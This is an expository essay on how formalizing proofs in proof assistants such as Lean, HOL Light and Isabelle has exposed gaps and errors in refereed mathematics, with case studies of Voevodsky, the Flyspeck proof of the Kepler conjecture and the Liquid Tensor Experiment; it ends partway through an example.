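# What formalization projects have revealed about errors in trusted proofs

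## How people check proofs and how machines check them

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians normally publish informal proofs and rely on trained readers to fill in the missing steps. In a formal proof, the author writes every inference in a fixed logical language, and a program checks each one against the rules of that logic. Logicians have understood since the early twentieth century that mathematics could in principle be written this way, and since the 1960s programmers have built software called proof assistants to make this practical. People have formalized published theorems, results from computer science, and proofs that working programs are correct. Experts had already reviewed and approved much of this material, so formalizing it also gives it a second, far stricter check.

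### What a referee does

The first outsider to check a new proof is usually a journal referee, a mathematician in the same field who reads the paper before publication. The sociologist Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, drew on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and on about 100 referees' reports. Most papers get only one referee, because editors think refereeing is too much work to duplicate. Interviewees said a review usually takes eight to ten hours, though some had spent fifty or more on one paper.

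Few referees read a proof line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, skip the steps that seem standard, and spend their time where earlier attempts failed or where a result looks too strong for the methods behind it. One referee would open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing that the difficulty had to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Referees also generally know who the author is, and they read an established specialist's paper less closely than a recent PhD's, although they are warier when the specialist is working in another field.

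Written proofs more or less force this way of reading. A proof that spelled out every inference would be too long for anyone to take in, so authors skip what they expect colleagues to reconstruct, such as routine algebra, the proof of a standard theorem, or a case that runs like the one before it. The phrase "it is easy to see that" often marks such an omission. The philosopher D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calls an omission benign when a knowledgeable reader can tell exactly what is missing and needs little invention to supply it. But a gap the author has overlooked looks the same on the page. Greiffenhagen's interviewees seldom caught outright mistakes as referees. Much more often they met a step they could not follow, and they could not always tell whether the fault lay in the proof or in their own understanding. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's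 Last Theorem, he emailed Wiles frequent questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw that Wiles later repaired. Katz had earlier attended Wiles's lectures on the same material without noticing the flaw.

Mathematicians know all this and accept proofs anyway. D'Alessandro argues that their working standard is closer to "believed to be correct in outline" than to accuracy in every detail. For instance, Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incomplete arguments and some false statements. Several groups worked through the papers, found that Perelman's own methods could fix every problem they identified, and credited him with the proof. Most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed believed that mistakes in important papers are eventually found because other people try to use the results. They may well be right, but their impressions cannot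 confirm it, since editors don't know about errors that nobody has noticed.

### What a proof assistant does

In a proof assistant, people or AI systems write mathematics as a kind of computer code. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light.

The user first defines each term or takes its definition from a library of material that the system has already checked. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that when prose has conflated two notions, the difference becomes clear as soon as someone has to write each of them down. The user then writes the formal statement, which expresses the theorem in terms of those definitions. Next, the user writes the proof script, a series of instructions such as "argue by induction" or "apply this earlier lemma". The proof assistant expands the script into a complete logical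 derivation and shows what remains to be proved after each instruction. Finally, a small program called the kernel checks every inference in the derivation against the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them.

This division of labour means that users do not need to trust most of the software. A proof assistant contains a great deal of automation that searches for proofs and fills in tedious steps, and some of it will have faults. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel also applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, as it did in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), where AI agents produced some of the proofs. The kernel itself must be correct, because a fault there, known as a soundness bug, can let through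 a proof of something false. Even one such proof would be very damaging because, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes, every statement follows from a falsehood in ordinary logic.

### A missing condition

The claim that every finite set of real numbers has a greatest element is false as worded, because the empty set is finite and has no elements. The usual argument is to pick any element, compare it with the others one at a time, and keep the larger number at each comparison. The set is finite, so the process ends, and the number left is the greatest. The error is in the first step, which assumes that the set has an element to pick. Most readers will miss this because they picture a set with something in it and supply the word "nonempty" without noticing.

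The formal claim is that every finite set S of real numbers contains a number a such that b ≤ a for every b in S. A natural script uses induction to prove the claim first for the empty set, then to show that it still holds when a new element is added. The proof assistant starts with the empty set and displays the goal of producing a number that belongs to it. No instruction can meet that goal, so the user has to go back and add the condition that S is nonempty. The empty case then disappears because it contradicts the condition.

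The new condition makes the other half of the proof slightly longer. Suppose the user adds a number c to a set S. If S was empty, c is now the greatest element. Otherwise S had a greatest element m, and the larger of m and c is now the greatest. This division into cases was also missing from the informal argument.

Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, contains a theorem of this type for least values, and LeanSearch, a search tool for the library, shows "nonempty" among the theorem's conditions. Mathlib's operation for taking the maximum of a finite set, however, accepts the empty set, for which it returns a special "bottom" value instead of an ordinary element, according to the documentation page *Maximum and minimum of finite sets*. Both choices are sound, but a user who mistakes one for the other may end up with a different theorem from the one intended.

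### What a successful check leaves open

According to Lean's reference manual, a double blue check mark beside a theorem in the editor means only that the kernel has accepted a proof that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel cannot test whether the statement expresses what its author meant. If a library defined multiplication wrongly, every checked theorem about multiplication would be a correct theorem about some other operation. A mismatch between a formal statement and its informal original is called a misformalization, and only a person or another system comparing the two can find it.

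*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) distinguishes between the proposition encoded in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that people advertise. Lean's kernel verifies only the encoded proposition.

The trusted base of a checked result is everything that must be right for the result to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the kernel, the definitions, the formal statement and the hardware, though some writers use the term for the kernel alone. For software, it also includes the specification, which states formally what the program should do, and any code that nobody has proved correct. Users can shrink parts of this base. Lean's manual describes a tool for high-risk cases that replays a proof outside the system that built it, optionally with an independent checker, and confirms that the theorem proved matches a statement written beforehand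 in a trusted file. Somebody still has to get that statement right. The real advantage over refereeing is that the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, though it can rest on a long chain of definitions.

### Grades of error

An "error in a proof" can be almost anything from a wrong subscript to a false theorem, so a scale of severity is useful.

1. A misprint is a slip that a competent reader corrects from the context.
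2. A gap is a step that the written argument does not justify, whether or not the step is true.
3. A repairable error is a false step or lemma that someone can replace without losing the main theorem.
4. A fatal error leaves the theorem, as stated, either false or no longer proved.

Gaps are the hardest to grade because authors leave so many of them on purpose. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) counts a missing step as critical if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not supply it by standard methods. One of its examples is an induction with a missing or wrong base case, which was also the problem with the greatest element, though on a trivial scale. The *Human Audit* adds a category for checks too shallow to support a judgement either way. A referee who finds no error in a step may have verified it or may only have found it plausible.

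Terms vary between writers. D'Alessandro calls an error fatal if it makes the argument incorrect as written, even if experts could fix it with existing techniques. An error that experts could fix this way is repairable on the scale above.

A theorem can be true even if a proof of it is wrong. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper that was in press at *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after he found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Two years later someone else proved the result.

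### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made two errors that went unrecognized for years, one repairable and one fatal. The fatal one came first and concerned Alexander Grothendieck's proposal that ∞-groupoids capture a space's homotopy type, meaning everything about its shape that survives continuous deformation. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure that records the points of a space, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky (1991), in *∞-groupoids and homotopy types*, claimed to prove the proposal for strict ∞-groupoids, in which the laws for composing paths hold as exact equations. In weak ∞-groupoids, which are more complicated, those laws hold only up to further deformation.

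In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true. Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that strict structures cannot represent even the ordinary two-dimensional sphere once one keeps track of its shape up to dimension three. The central calculation is short. Deformations of a path can combine in two ways, side by side (written · here) or one after the other (written ∘), and in a strict structure the two obey an exact law:

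(a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d)

Let a and b be deformations of a path that stays at one point, and let e be the deformation that changes nothing. Then

a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b,

and the same calculation with the places exchanged gives a ∘ b = b · a. The order of a and b therefore makes no difference at all. On the sphere, exchanging them takes a further deformation, which carries information about dimension three, and a strict structure has nowhere to record it. Simpson regarded the phenomenon as well known. What he added was a proof that it defeats every reasonable way of turning strict groupoids into spaces, Kapranov and Voevodsky's included.

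Voevodsky did not believe it. He told the story in an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study's newsletter (2014). He and Kapranov had considered a similar objection themselves and had convinced each other that it did not apply, and he remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013. He blamed two things. Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the faulty step, so the mistake might have been in either paper. And both authors had strong reputations by then: other researchers quietly stopped using the theorem, but nobody came forward to challenge them on it. (The essay gives 1989 as the year of publication. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* list for Voevodsky has a two-page announcement in 1990 and the full paper in 1991, in connection with meetings held in 1989 and 1990.)

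Finding the bad step took longer still. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) described Simpson's result as largely accepted but the location of the mistake as still unclear. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, Hadzihasanovic (2020) traced the mistake to the sentence beginning "Therefore there exists a sequence" in the proof of Lemma 3.4, and gave a counterexample to it. He also proved a version of the flawed paper's first half, so the error affects the second half. Anyone formalizing Lemma 3.4 would have had to prove that sentence, which is impossible because it is false.

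Voevodsky began looking for a proof assistant around 2000, when he still believed the theorem, so the fatal error cannot have been his reason. By his own account, the reason was a different paper, written in 1992–93, on which he and his collaborators had built their approach to motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onward and used it in their work. Voevodsky did not discover that a key lemma was false until 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

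"This story got me scared," Voevodsky wrote. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author is hardly ever checked in detail if it resembles arguments known to be correct. Greiffenhagen's editors would later describe something close to this. His new work was more intricate than anything in the faulty papers, and he could not see who would catch the mistakes in it. People had found both of the old errors, so his case is evidence of the weakness of refereeing more than of the power of proof assistants. The proof assistants available around 2000 did not suit his kind of mathematics, and he went on to develop univalent foundations, a new logical basis for mathematics that he meant to serve both human reasoning and computer checking.

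In his lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (March 2014), Voevodsky reported that he now did his mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes. He recalled that computer verification had once been almost a forbidden subject among mathematicians, and he named Thomas Hales and Carlos Simpson among the few who had persisted with it.

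## The Kepler conjecture and the Flyspeck project

In 1998 Thomas Hales and his former student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. A panel of referees could not finish checking the proof, so Hales turned to computer verification and started Flyspeck, a project to formalize it. Voevodsky later named him among the few who had persisted with computer verification. The full proof was published in 2006, while Flyspeck was under way, without complete certification from the referees. Flyspeck finished in 2014. The published errata and the formal proof concern different versions of the argument.

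### The conjecture and the original proof

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the face-centred cubic packing, which Johannes Kepler described in 1611. The balls in this packing fill π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Shifting its hexagonal layers can produce infinitely many other packings with the same density.

The obvious strategy is to give each ball its own cell, made of the points closer to its centre than to any other, and to show that no ball fills more than 0.74 of its cell. That is false. As the review *Dense sphere packings* (2015) explains, twelve balls around a central one can enclose it in a regular dodecahedron, of which it fills about 0.755. A proof therefore needs a cleverer way of dividing up space, in which crowded spots pay for themselves nearby. Hales and Ferguson designed a very complicated one, and then argued by contradiction in four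 connected parts, which Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, outlines:

1. The text uses the division of space to turn a claim about infinitely many balls into a claim about one ball and its near neighbours.
2. The neighbours in any counterexample form a plane graph, a network drawn without crossings, with ball centres as nodes and lines between centres that are close together. The text proves that such a graph must be "tame", meaning that it meets a long list of conditions. A computer program then lists all tame graphs.
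3. For each graph on the list, linear programs show that no real arrangement of balls could produce it.
4. About a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most of them in six variables or fewer, support the rest of the argument. Computers proved these too.

*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example of the third part, showing that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 cannot both hold. Replacing x² with y turns the first inequality into x + y ≤ 3, which is linear. Since x ≥ 2, y is at least 4, so x + y is at least 6, a contradiction. The linear version omits the constraint y = x², but omitting a constraint can only add solutions, so if the looser system has none, neither does the original. When the looser system has a solution, the program splits the problem into cases and tries again.

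Checking the inequalities requires interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with ranges that are certain to contain the true value, so that rounding cannot hide an error. For example, when x is between 1 and 2, subtracting the range of arctan x from the range of x gives a range of −0.11 to 1.22 for x − arctan x, which does not rule out negative values. A sharper method that also uses derivatives gives 0.108 to 0.927, which proves that the expression is positive. For the inequalities in the Kepler proof, the programs had to cut the domain into small boxes and repeat this process on each.

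Hales, Harrison and colleagues report in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that Hales's code for the proof ran to well over 50,000 lines in several languages, and that Ferguson's separate programs for many of the same calculations ran to 137,000. The code changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and each change affected every calculation after it. Hales and Ferguson had heavily optimized the programs so they would finish in days or weeks, often without comments explaining how.

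### Twelve referees

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked for Hales's paper and assigned it twelve referees, while most journals use one to three. There was reason for care because another journal had published Wu-Yi Hsiang's 100-page proof of the conjecture in 1993. Most mathematicians now reject that proof, and Hales had published counterexamples to Hsiang's work.

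Gábor Fejes Tóth led the panel, which ran a seminar in Budapest over three years. The code and its data came to about three gigabytes, far too much to inspect, so the referees ran consistency checks, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step and studied the logic of the programs. They found no errors, and in July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain the proof was sound. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the panel would never be able to certify the proof because "they have run out of energy".

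He also wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have changed the outcome. The proof had arrived as a series of papers, about 250 pages in all, with notation and definitions that changed from paper to paper. MacPherson had asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson had not wanted to spend another year on it.

The 99% figure expressed the referees' degree of belief and was not based on any measurement. In their foreword to the full proof, the editors wrote more informatively that detailed checks of specific assertions "found them to be essentially correct in every case tested". This is good evidence that a typical assertion is correct, but the proof depends on all of them, and a sample can easily miss a few that are wrong.

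The *Annals* published an abridged version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the whole proof in 2006. The *Annals* editors adopted a policy under which the computer part of such a proof might not be checked line by line. Hales had announced Flyspeck in January 2003, while he was still waiting for publication. He later said the project was born of frustration and called it "an effort to bypass the referees". The name comes from the letters FPK, for Formal Proof of Kepler.

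### The published errata

In 2010 Hales and five co-authors published a list of corrections to the 2006 text, as part of their revision paper. It has 47 entries, each tied to a page. Two of these only refer the reader to another entry, which leaves 45. Counting each entry once, even where it corrects several lines, and sorting by what the correction changes gives this breakdown:

| What the entry corrects | Number | Examples |
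|---|---|---|
| A missing or faulty step in the argument | 4 | The polygon assumption, Lemma 16.7, Lemma 10.14, a missing case |
| A definition or statement that does not fit its use | 13 | Two conflicting definitions of one term |
| A wrong symbol, number or cross-reference | 16 | 0.2274 printed for 0.02274 |
| Wording, or text in the wrong place | 12 | "Start" for "star", a whole section misplaced |

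Another reader might move a few entries between the middle rows. The total also depends on the version. The preprint *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) treats Lemma 11.27 as a wrong citation and has one fewer entry on Theorem 12.1. This count excludes corrections to the computer code and to the printed inequalities, which are in a separate file.

The 28 entries in the bottom two rows are close to misprints. The misplaced decimal makes a printed constant ten times too large, but correcting it changes nothing else around it.

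The 13 ill-fitting definitions and statements are more interesting, because an expert overlooks them and a proof assistant would not. For example, the text states Theorem 12.1 for one type of region but later applies it to smaller pieces that the statement does not cover. The proof does cover them, so the theorem only needed restating. One of the corrections to Lemma 9.7 adds a missing assumption that a certain set is not empty, as in the example of the greatest element.

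The remaining four entries concern the argument itself. In the smallest, a classification left out certain tetrahedra, and adding an alternative to one condition includes them.

Lemma 10.14 combined two ways of cutting up space that nobody had shown to be compatible. The repair cuts up part of the region differently. It no longer guarantees that certain terms are never positive, but a routine calculation shows that the total stays below the required bound.

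In Lemma 16.7, the proof divided a cluster into two halves and cited an earlier theorem to bound the score of each half by 0, but the theorem does not give that bound directly. The repair splits the problem into cases by the heights of two corners, with cutoffs at 2.1 and 2.3, and uses six computer calculations. When both corners are low, it proves the later results without the bound.

The remaining entry, the polygon assumption, needed its own new section. On the severity scale used here, the missing case is a repairable error because the printed condition was wrong. The other three are gaps, and none of the 45 is fatal.

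The twelve referees reviewed the 1998 papers, but the errata concern the 2006 text, so the list is not a count of the errors the referees missed. At least one error arose in between, when the definition of a constant called δ_loop, present in a 2002 preprint, was accidentally left out of the published version.

### The polygon gap

The largest gap was in the main estimate, the most difficult part of the text. Projecting the neighbours of one ball onto a sphere around its centre, and drawing lines between those that are close together, divides the sphere into regions. The main estimate bounds a score for each region. Its proof assumes that every region is bounded by a simple polygon, a single closed loop that never touches itself. But a region may surround a separate triangle of balls, so that its boundary is in two pieces, or two pieces of the boundary may meet at a single point.

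The original text dealt with these cases by sliding a loose piece rigidly over the sphere until it was close enough to another piece for a new line to join them. Sliding does not change the scores, so a bound for the tidy arrangement also holds for the untidy one. But the balls have radius 1, so two centres can never be closer than 2. The argument did not account for the possibility that, before any new line could form, a moving ball might hit another ball hidden from it behind a line of the drawing. The sliding would then have to stop while the region was still not a polygon, and the estimate would not cover it.

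In the revision paper, Hales and colleagues proved that this collision never happens. They supposed that two centres, v and w, had come within distance 2 with at least one line passing between them, and derived a contradiction for each possible pattern of lines. When three lines share an endpoint, for instance, the angle from v to w around a certain axis is less than 1.4 radians, but the spaces between the three lines take up at least 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 radians. The argument took 13 lemmas and about 13 pages. The claim in the original text was true, and only its justification was incomplete, but the 2017 account still calls this the most significant error that anybody found.

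The authors also had to ask whether the gap affected the proof of the dodecahedral conjecture, which uses similar methods. It did not, because the arrangement that causes the problem does not occur in that proof.

The polygon gap came to light while the team was preparing what they called the blueprint, a much more detailed text for people to formalize from. No proof assistant detected it, and the formalization of that text was still at an early stage when the team published the repair. Jeffrey Lagarias, in his preface to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), credits "the initial process of formalization" with uncovering the gap, which is fair if the process includes writing the blueprint. A patient enough author could have found it without software. But Hales and Ferguson had declined to rewrite the proof for human referees, and the prospect of a machine check, which would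 allow no omissions, led to the more detailed text.

### Checking the list of graphs

A single omission from the list of tame graphs could have been disastrous for the original proof, because each graph represented a possible counterexample and nobody would have examined the missing one. The revision paper says that the referees had given only "a passing glance" to the program that generated the list, which was more than 2,000 lines of Java.

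Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the enumeration in the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle, proved that their version could not miss a tame graph, ran it and compared the output with the original list. The original list was complete but nearly twice as long as necessary, with 5,128 graphs instead of 2,771. Some of the extra graphs were relabeled copies of others, and some were not tame, partly because the Java program had skipped certain conditions to save time. The extra graphs did no harm because they only added candidates to eliminate with linear programs.

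This result depends on what "plane graph" means. Bauer and Nipkow defined a plane graph as anything that the original generating procedure could produce. They had therefore proved that the list included every tame graph the procedure could produce, but not that the procedure could produce every plane graph. Flyspeck later addressed this question by relating their definition to a standard one based on Euler's formula. Hales did some of that work and found it very unpleasant, because he was verifying the third successive translation of an old Java program that hadn't been written with verification in mind.

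The Java program did have a bug, in a shortcut that exploited symmetry. The original proof never triggered it, so the 1998 output was correct. When Hales reused the program for a new version of the proof, the bug made an early draft miss two graphs. The formalization exposed the bug. Confirming the program's output once had evidently not shown that the program was safe to reuse.

### A rebuilt proof

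The formal proof does not follow the text that the referees read. That text kept growing as Hales prepared it for formalization, mostly because the original division of space was so complicated to describe exactly. At one point it was nearly 600 pages long, and he feared it would reach 1,000.

In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a much simpler partition of space. His calculations were incomplete and did not prove the conjecture, but Hales rebuilt the argument on the new partition. This shortened the text but required more cases and longer computations. Hales published the new argument in the 2012 book *Dense Sphere Packings*, which served as the final blueprint for the formalization. The book also replaces plane graphs with hypermaps, a more algebraic structure that Georges Gonthier had used in formalizing the four colour theorem.

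The central claim of the new version is short enough to state. Put the centre of one ball at the origin, and let V be the set of neighbouring centres at distances between 2 and 2.52. Then

Σ (2.52 − |v|) / 0.52 ≤ 12, summed over all v in V.

A neighbour that touches the central ball counts as 1, a neighbour at distance 2.52 counts as 0, and one in between counts as a fraction. The inequality limits the total for any central ball to 12. According to Hales, the nonlinear inequalities used in the formal proof are completely different from those of 1998, although the methods for proving them are much the same.

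Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who copy the original proof faithfully, and revisionists, who try to improve it, and he considers himself a revisionist. Week after week he asked whether it would help more to formalize the existing argument or to revise it, and until near the end he chose to revise. Unlike projects that start from a polished second-generation proof, his started from a new proof that had not been through the usual review.

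The choice limits what Flyspeck shows about the original proof. A formal proof establishes that its theorem is true, as long as the trusted base is sound, but not that an earlier text reached the same conclusion by valid steps. Hales and colleagues write in the 2017 account that they cannot assert that the original proof is free of errors or that its code is free of bugs. The check of the graph list is a partial exception, since Bauer and Nipkow first carried it out on the original definition of tameness. By the time of the revision paper, Steven Obua had also formally eliminated 2,565 of the 2,771 graphs using the simpler of the original linear programs. The other 206 needed constraints that he had not yet formalized.

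This doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to know the densest packing, but it does matter to a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the old papers, because that lemma has no formal proof. It also matters to anyone who uses the case to judge refereeing, because the four faults in the argument are only the ones people noticed before Hales moved to a different proof. Formalizing the 2006 text line by line might have revealed more, but there is little reason to try now that the theorem is secure.

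The 2017 account also reports that the project corrected "hundreds of small errors" during formalization. This figure is hard to use as evidence about trusted proofs, because the account does not itemize the errors and many were probably in drafts that no referee had approved. The team wrote the blueprint and the formal proof together, and revised the text whenever the formalization ran into trouble.

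### The cost and the weakest link

Hales, Solovyev and Hoang (2014) announced the completion of the project on 10 August 2014. It had taken an estimated 20 work-years, as Hales had predicted at the start, and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. Checking the nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor hours, which the team completed in less than a week on 32 cores in Microsoft's cloud. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results, and an anonymous referee of the 2017 account also reran the verification.

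A reader who wants to rely on the result has to understand the formal statement, and Hales kept it as simple as he could. A packing is a set V of points, any two of them at least 2 apart. The theorem says that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of points of V inside a ball of radius r around the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

The large ball has r³ times the volume of a ball in the packing, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r tends to zero as r grows. The statement does not mention volume or density, so a reader does not have to check how the library defines them. The authors also proved familiar facts about the notions it does use, such as π and the square root, as evidence that their definitions are correct.

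The rest of the trusted base is larger than in most formal proofs. HOL Light, the proof assistant used for most of the proof, has a kernel of only a few hundred lines, and the team replayed the main argument in a second system, HOL Zero. But they had divided the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and proved them in separate sessions, and HOL Light cannot import theorems from another session. So they made a modified version that accepts a theorem if a digital fingerprint of it, together with all the definitions and axioms behind it, matches one saved earlier. For the graph enumeration, Isabelle translates a formula into ordinary program code, runs the code and accepts the answer, so the translation and the compiler have to be trusted as well as the kernel.

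Mark Adams, who audited the project, argued that an auditor of a formal proof "must assume malicious intent", because a user under pressure to finish could exploit a flaw that nobody would trigger by accident.

Hales calls the transfer of Isabelle's result into HOL Light the weakest link. The theorem that every tame graph is on the list was proved only in Isabelle. Hales's team translated its statement and all the definitions it depends on into HOL Light by hand, and the translated statement is an assumption there. If the translation were wrong, the Isabelle proof would not justify that assumption, even if both systems worked correctly. The risk is probably small, because both systems read the list of graphs from the same file, their logics are closely related, and the translation involved copying definitions, with no mathematical reasoning. The systems differ in some known ways, such as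 what they return for the first element of an empty list, but the proof never relies on those cases.

In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced another, partly automated translation, and Alexey Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could check the whole classification itself in about 3,000 hours. When Hales wrote his retrospective in 2022, the project still relied on the hand translation, and someone had yet to check that Harrison's version agreed with it.

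## The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at the University of Bonn, asked for a machine check of one of his own proofs. He was not quite sure of the theorem, and as far as he knew, nobody else had examined the proof in detail. The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, a theory he was developing with Dustin Clausen. Over the next nineteen months, volunteers led by Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, checked the proof in Lean and confirmed the theorem, with a few repairs to the argument. The project is named after the theorem's "liquid" vector spaces and the progressive rock band Liquid Tension Experiment.

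### What the theorem says

Algebraists often study a structure by dividing it by a part of itself and looking at what remains. This works badly for structures that also have a topology, a notion of which points are near which. For example, the real numbers can have their usual topology or the discrete topology, in which no point is near any other. The map that sends each number in the discrete copy to itself in the usual copy is one-to-one and reaches every number. By the rules of algebra it should be an equivalence, but the two copies have different topologies.

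Clausen and Scholze solve this problem by replacing topological spaces with condensed sets. A condensed set records how profinite sets, which are limits of finite sets, map into it. For example, the infinite strings of decimal digits form a profinite set, and gluing together pairs that represent the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, turns it into the interval from 0 to 1. In this setting, the quotient of the usual real line by the discrete one has only one point but is not zero, and it encodes the difference between the two topologies.

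The theory was harder to develop over the real numbers than over other number systems. Banach spaces, the standard complete spaces of analysis, are not enough, because two of them can combine into a larger space that is not itself a Banach space. The theorem therefore allows p-Banach spaces, in which multiplying a vector by 2 multiplies its size by 2^p, for some p between 0 and 1. For example, if p = 1/2, the size of a vector (x, y) can be defined as √|x| + √|y|. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them has size √2, or about 1.41, so the vectors of size at most 1 do not form a convex set.

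Now let 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, let S be a profinite set, let V be a p-Banach space, and let M be the space of p′-measures on S, which spread real weights over S subject to a bound that depends on p′. The theorem is that

Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Ext¹ classifies the ways of building a larger object that contains V and gives M when divided by V. It is zero when the only way is to put V and M side by side, and the higher Ext groups measure subtler obstructions of the same kind. Because these groups vanish here, the pieces into which condensed mathematics breaks real spaces, which Scholze calls clouds of dust, do not recombine in unexpected ways. This lets mathematicians treat much of real functional analysis as algebra.

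### Why Scholze asked for a check

Scholze found the proof during one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he worked through a hangover to finish on the Friday because he doubted that he could rebuild the argument in his mind after a weekend away. He wrote it down that November.

Scholze wrote in his challenge of 5 December 2020 that for a theorem this basic, "being 99.9% sure is not enough". Other mathematicians would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake in the proof might never be found. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but none that he knew of had gone through this proof.

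He also worried that he could persuade others of a wrong proof. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for a wrong solution. Later he had a complete proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a major problem in arithmetic geometry, which "passed the judgment of some top mathematicians" and then turned out to contain a fatal mistake. He doesn't say how closely they had read it. Even so, this is an unusually direct report of leading experts accepting a false proof, and he had little reason to invent it because the mistake was his own.

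The new proof was easy to get wrong. Its central statement repeats the pattern "for all … there exists …" three times, so each constant may depend only on the quantities chosen before it. Scholze thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved.

### From lecture notes to Lean

Commelin worried that he would spend two years on the project and other mathematicians would dismiss it because Scholze had already proved the theorem. Scholze's public challenge was partly a response to that worry.

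The source was a set of lecture notes from a course in Bonn. The team split the work into proving Theorem 9.4 of the notes, which contains the hard estimates, and deducing the main theorem from it. By January 2021 they had stated Theorem 9.4 in Lean.

Theorem 9.4 is about complexes, which are chains of spaces joined by maps, where applying two successive maps always gives zero. A complex is exact if every element that a map sends to zero is the image of an element of the previous space. The theorem is a version of exactness with error bounds. The elements here are functions on a set of measures of bounded size, and restricting a function means keeping only its values on measures below a smaller bound. If a map sends x to something of size δ, then the restriction of x is within kδ of the image of an element of the previous space. The same k must work for every S and every V.

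Scholze had expected someone to write out an expanded version of the proof on paper first, as Hales did for Flyspeck. Instead, Commelin and his colleagues typed the lemmas into Lean more or less straight from the notes. In a March 2021 project chat, *truncation*, Commelin explained that he caught many small mistakes when writing in Lean, whereas with a blueprint he would "seriously mess up". Scholze remarked that Commelin seemed to be formalizing one lemma after another on the fly, and Commelin answered that it was going really well. When he got stuck on an inequality, he asked Scholze. Patrick Massot, another contributor, kept arguing for a detailed blueprint first, but the team mostly wrote its blueprint alongside the formal proof or after it. People found the largest gap in Flyspeck while writing the blueprint, whereas in the Liquid Tensor Experiment writing out the proof and checking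 it were nearly the same activity.

Commelin completed the proof of Theorem 9.4 on 29 May 2021. The second half took another year, largely because Lean's library lacked the general algebra this part needed. According to the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update, contributors had to develop the theory of Ext groups and prove that condensed abelian groups have the properties it requires. They finished the full theorem on 14 July 2022. The code came to 90,967 lines, according to Commelin's *blogpost* thread (2022), compared with about half a million for Flyspeck.

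The final statement takes a few lines of Lean, but it depends on several thousand definitions, which makes it much harder to audit than Flyspeck's. Commelin and Topaz (2023) point out in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that a malicious team could have defined Ext to be zero everywhere, which would make the theorem trivial. To show that they had not done this, the contributors, like the Flyspeck team, proved familiar facts about the objects in the statement. One of these is that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n, which is not zero when n is greater than 1. Such tests cannot prove that a definition is right, but they make an accidental mistake much less likely to go unnoticed.

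### An infimum that is not a minimum

The fault that worried Scholze most concerned the size of elements in a quotient. In the quotient of a space by a subspace, each element is a coset, a set of vectors that differ from one another by members of the subspace. The quotient norm of a coset is the infimum of its members' sizes, the greatest number that none of them falls below. The argument relied on an unjustified assumption that some member attains this infimum.

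A small example shows that this can fail. Consider sequences x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) of real numbers that tend to 0, and let the size of a sequence be its largest entry in absolute value. Define

f(x) = x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + …

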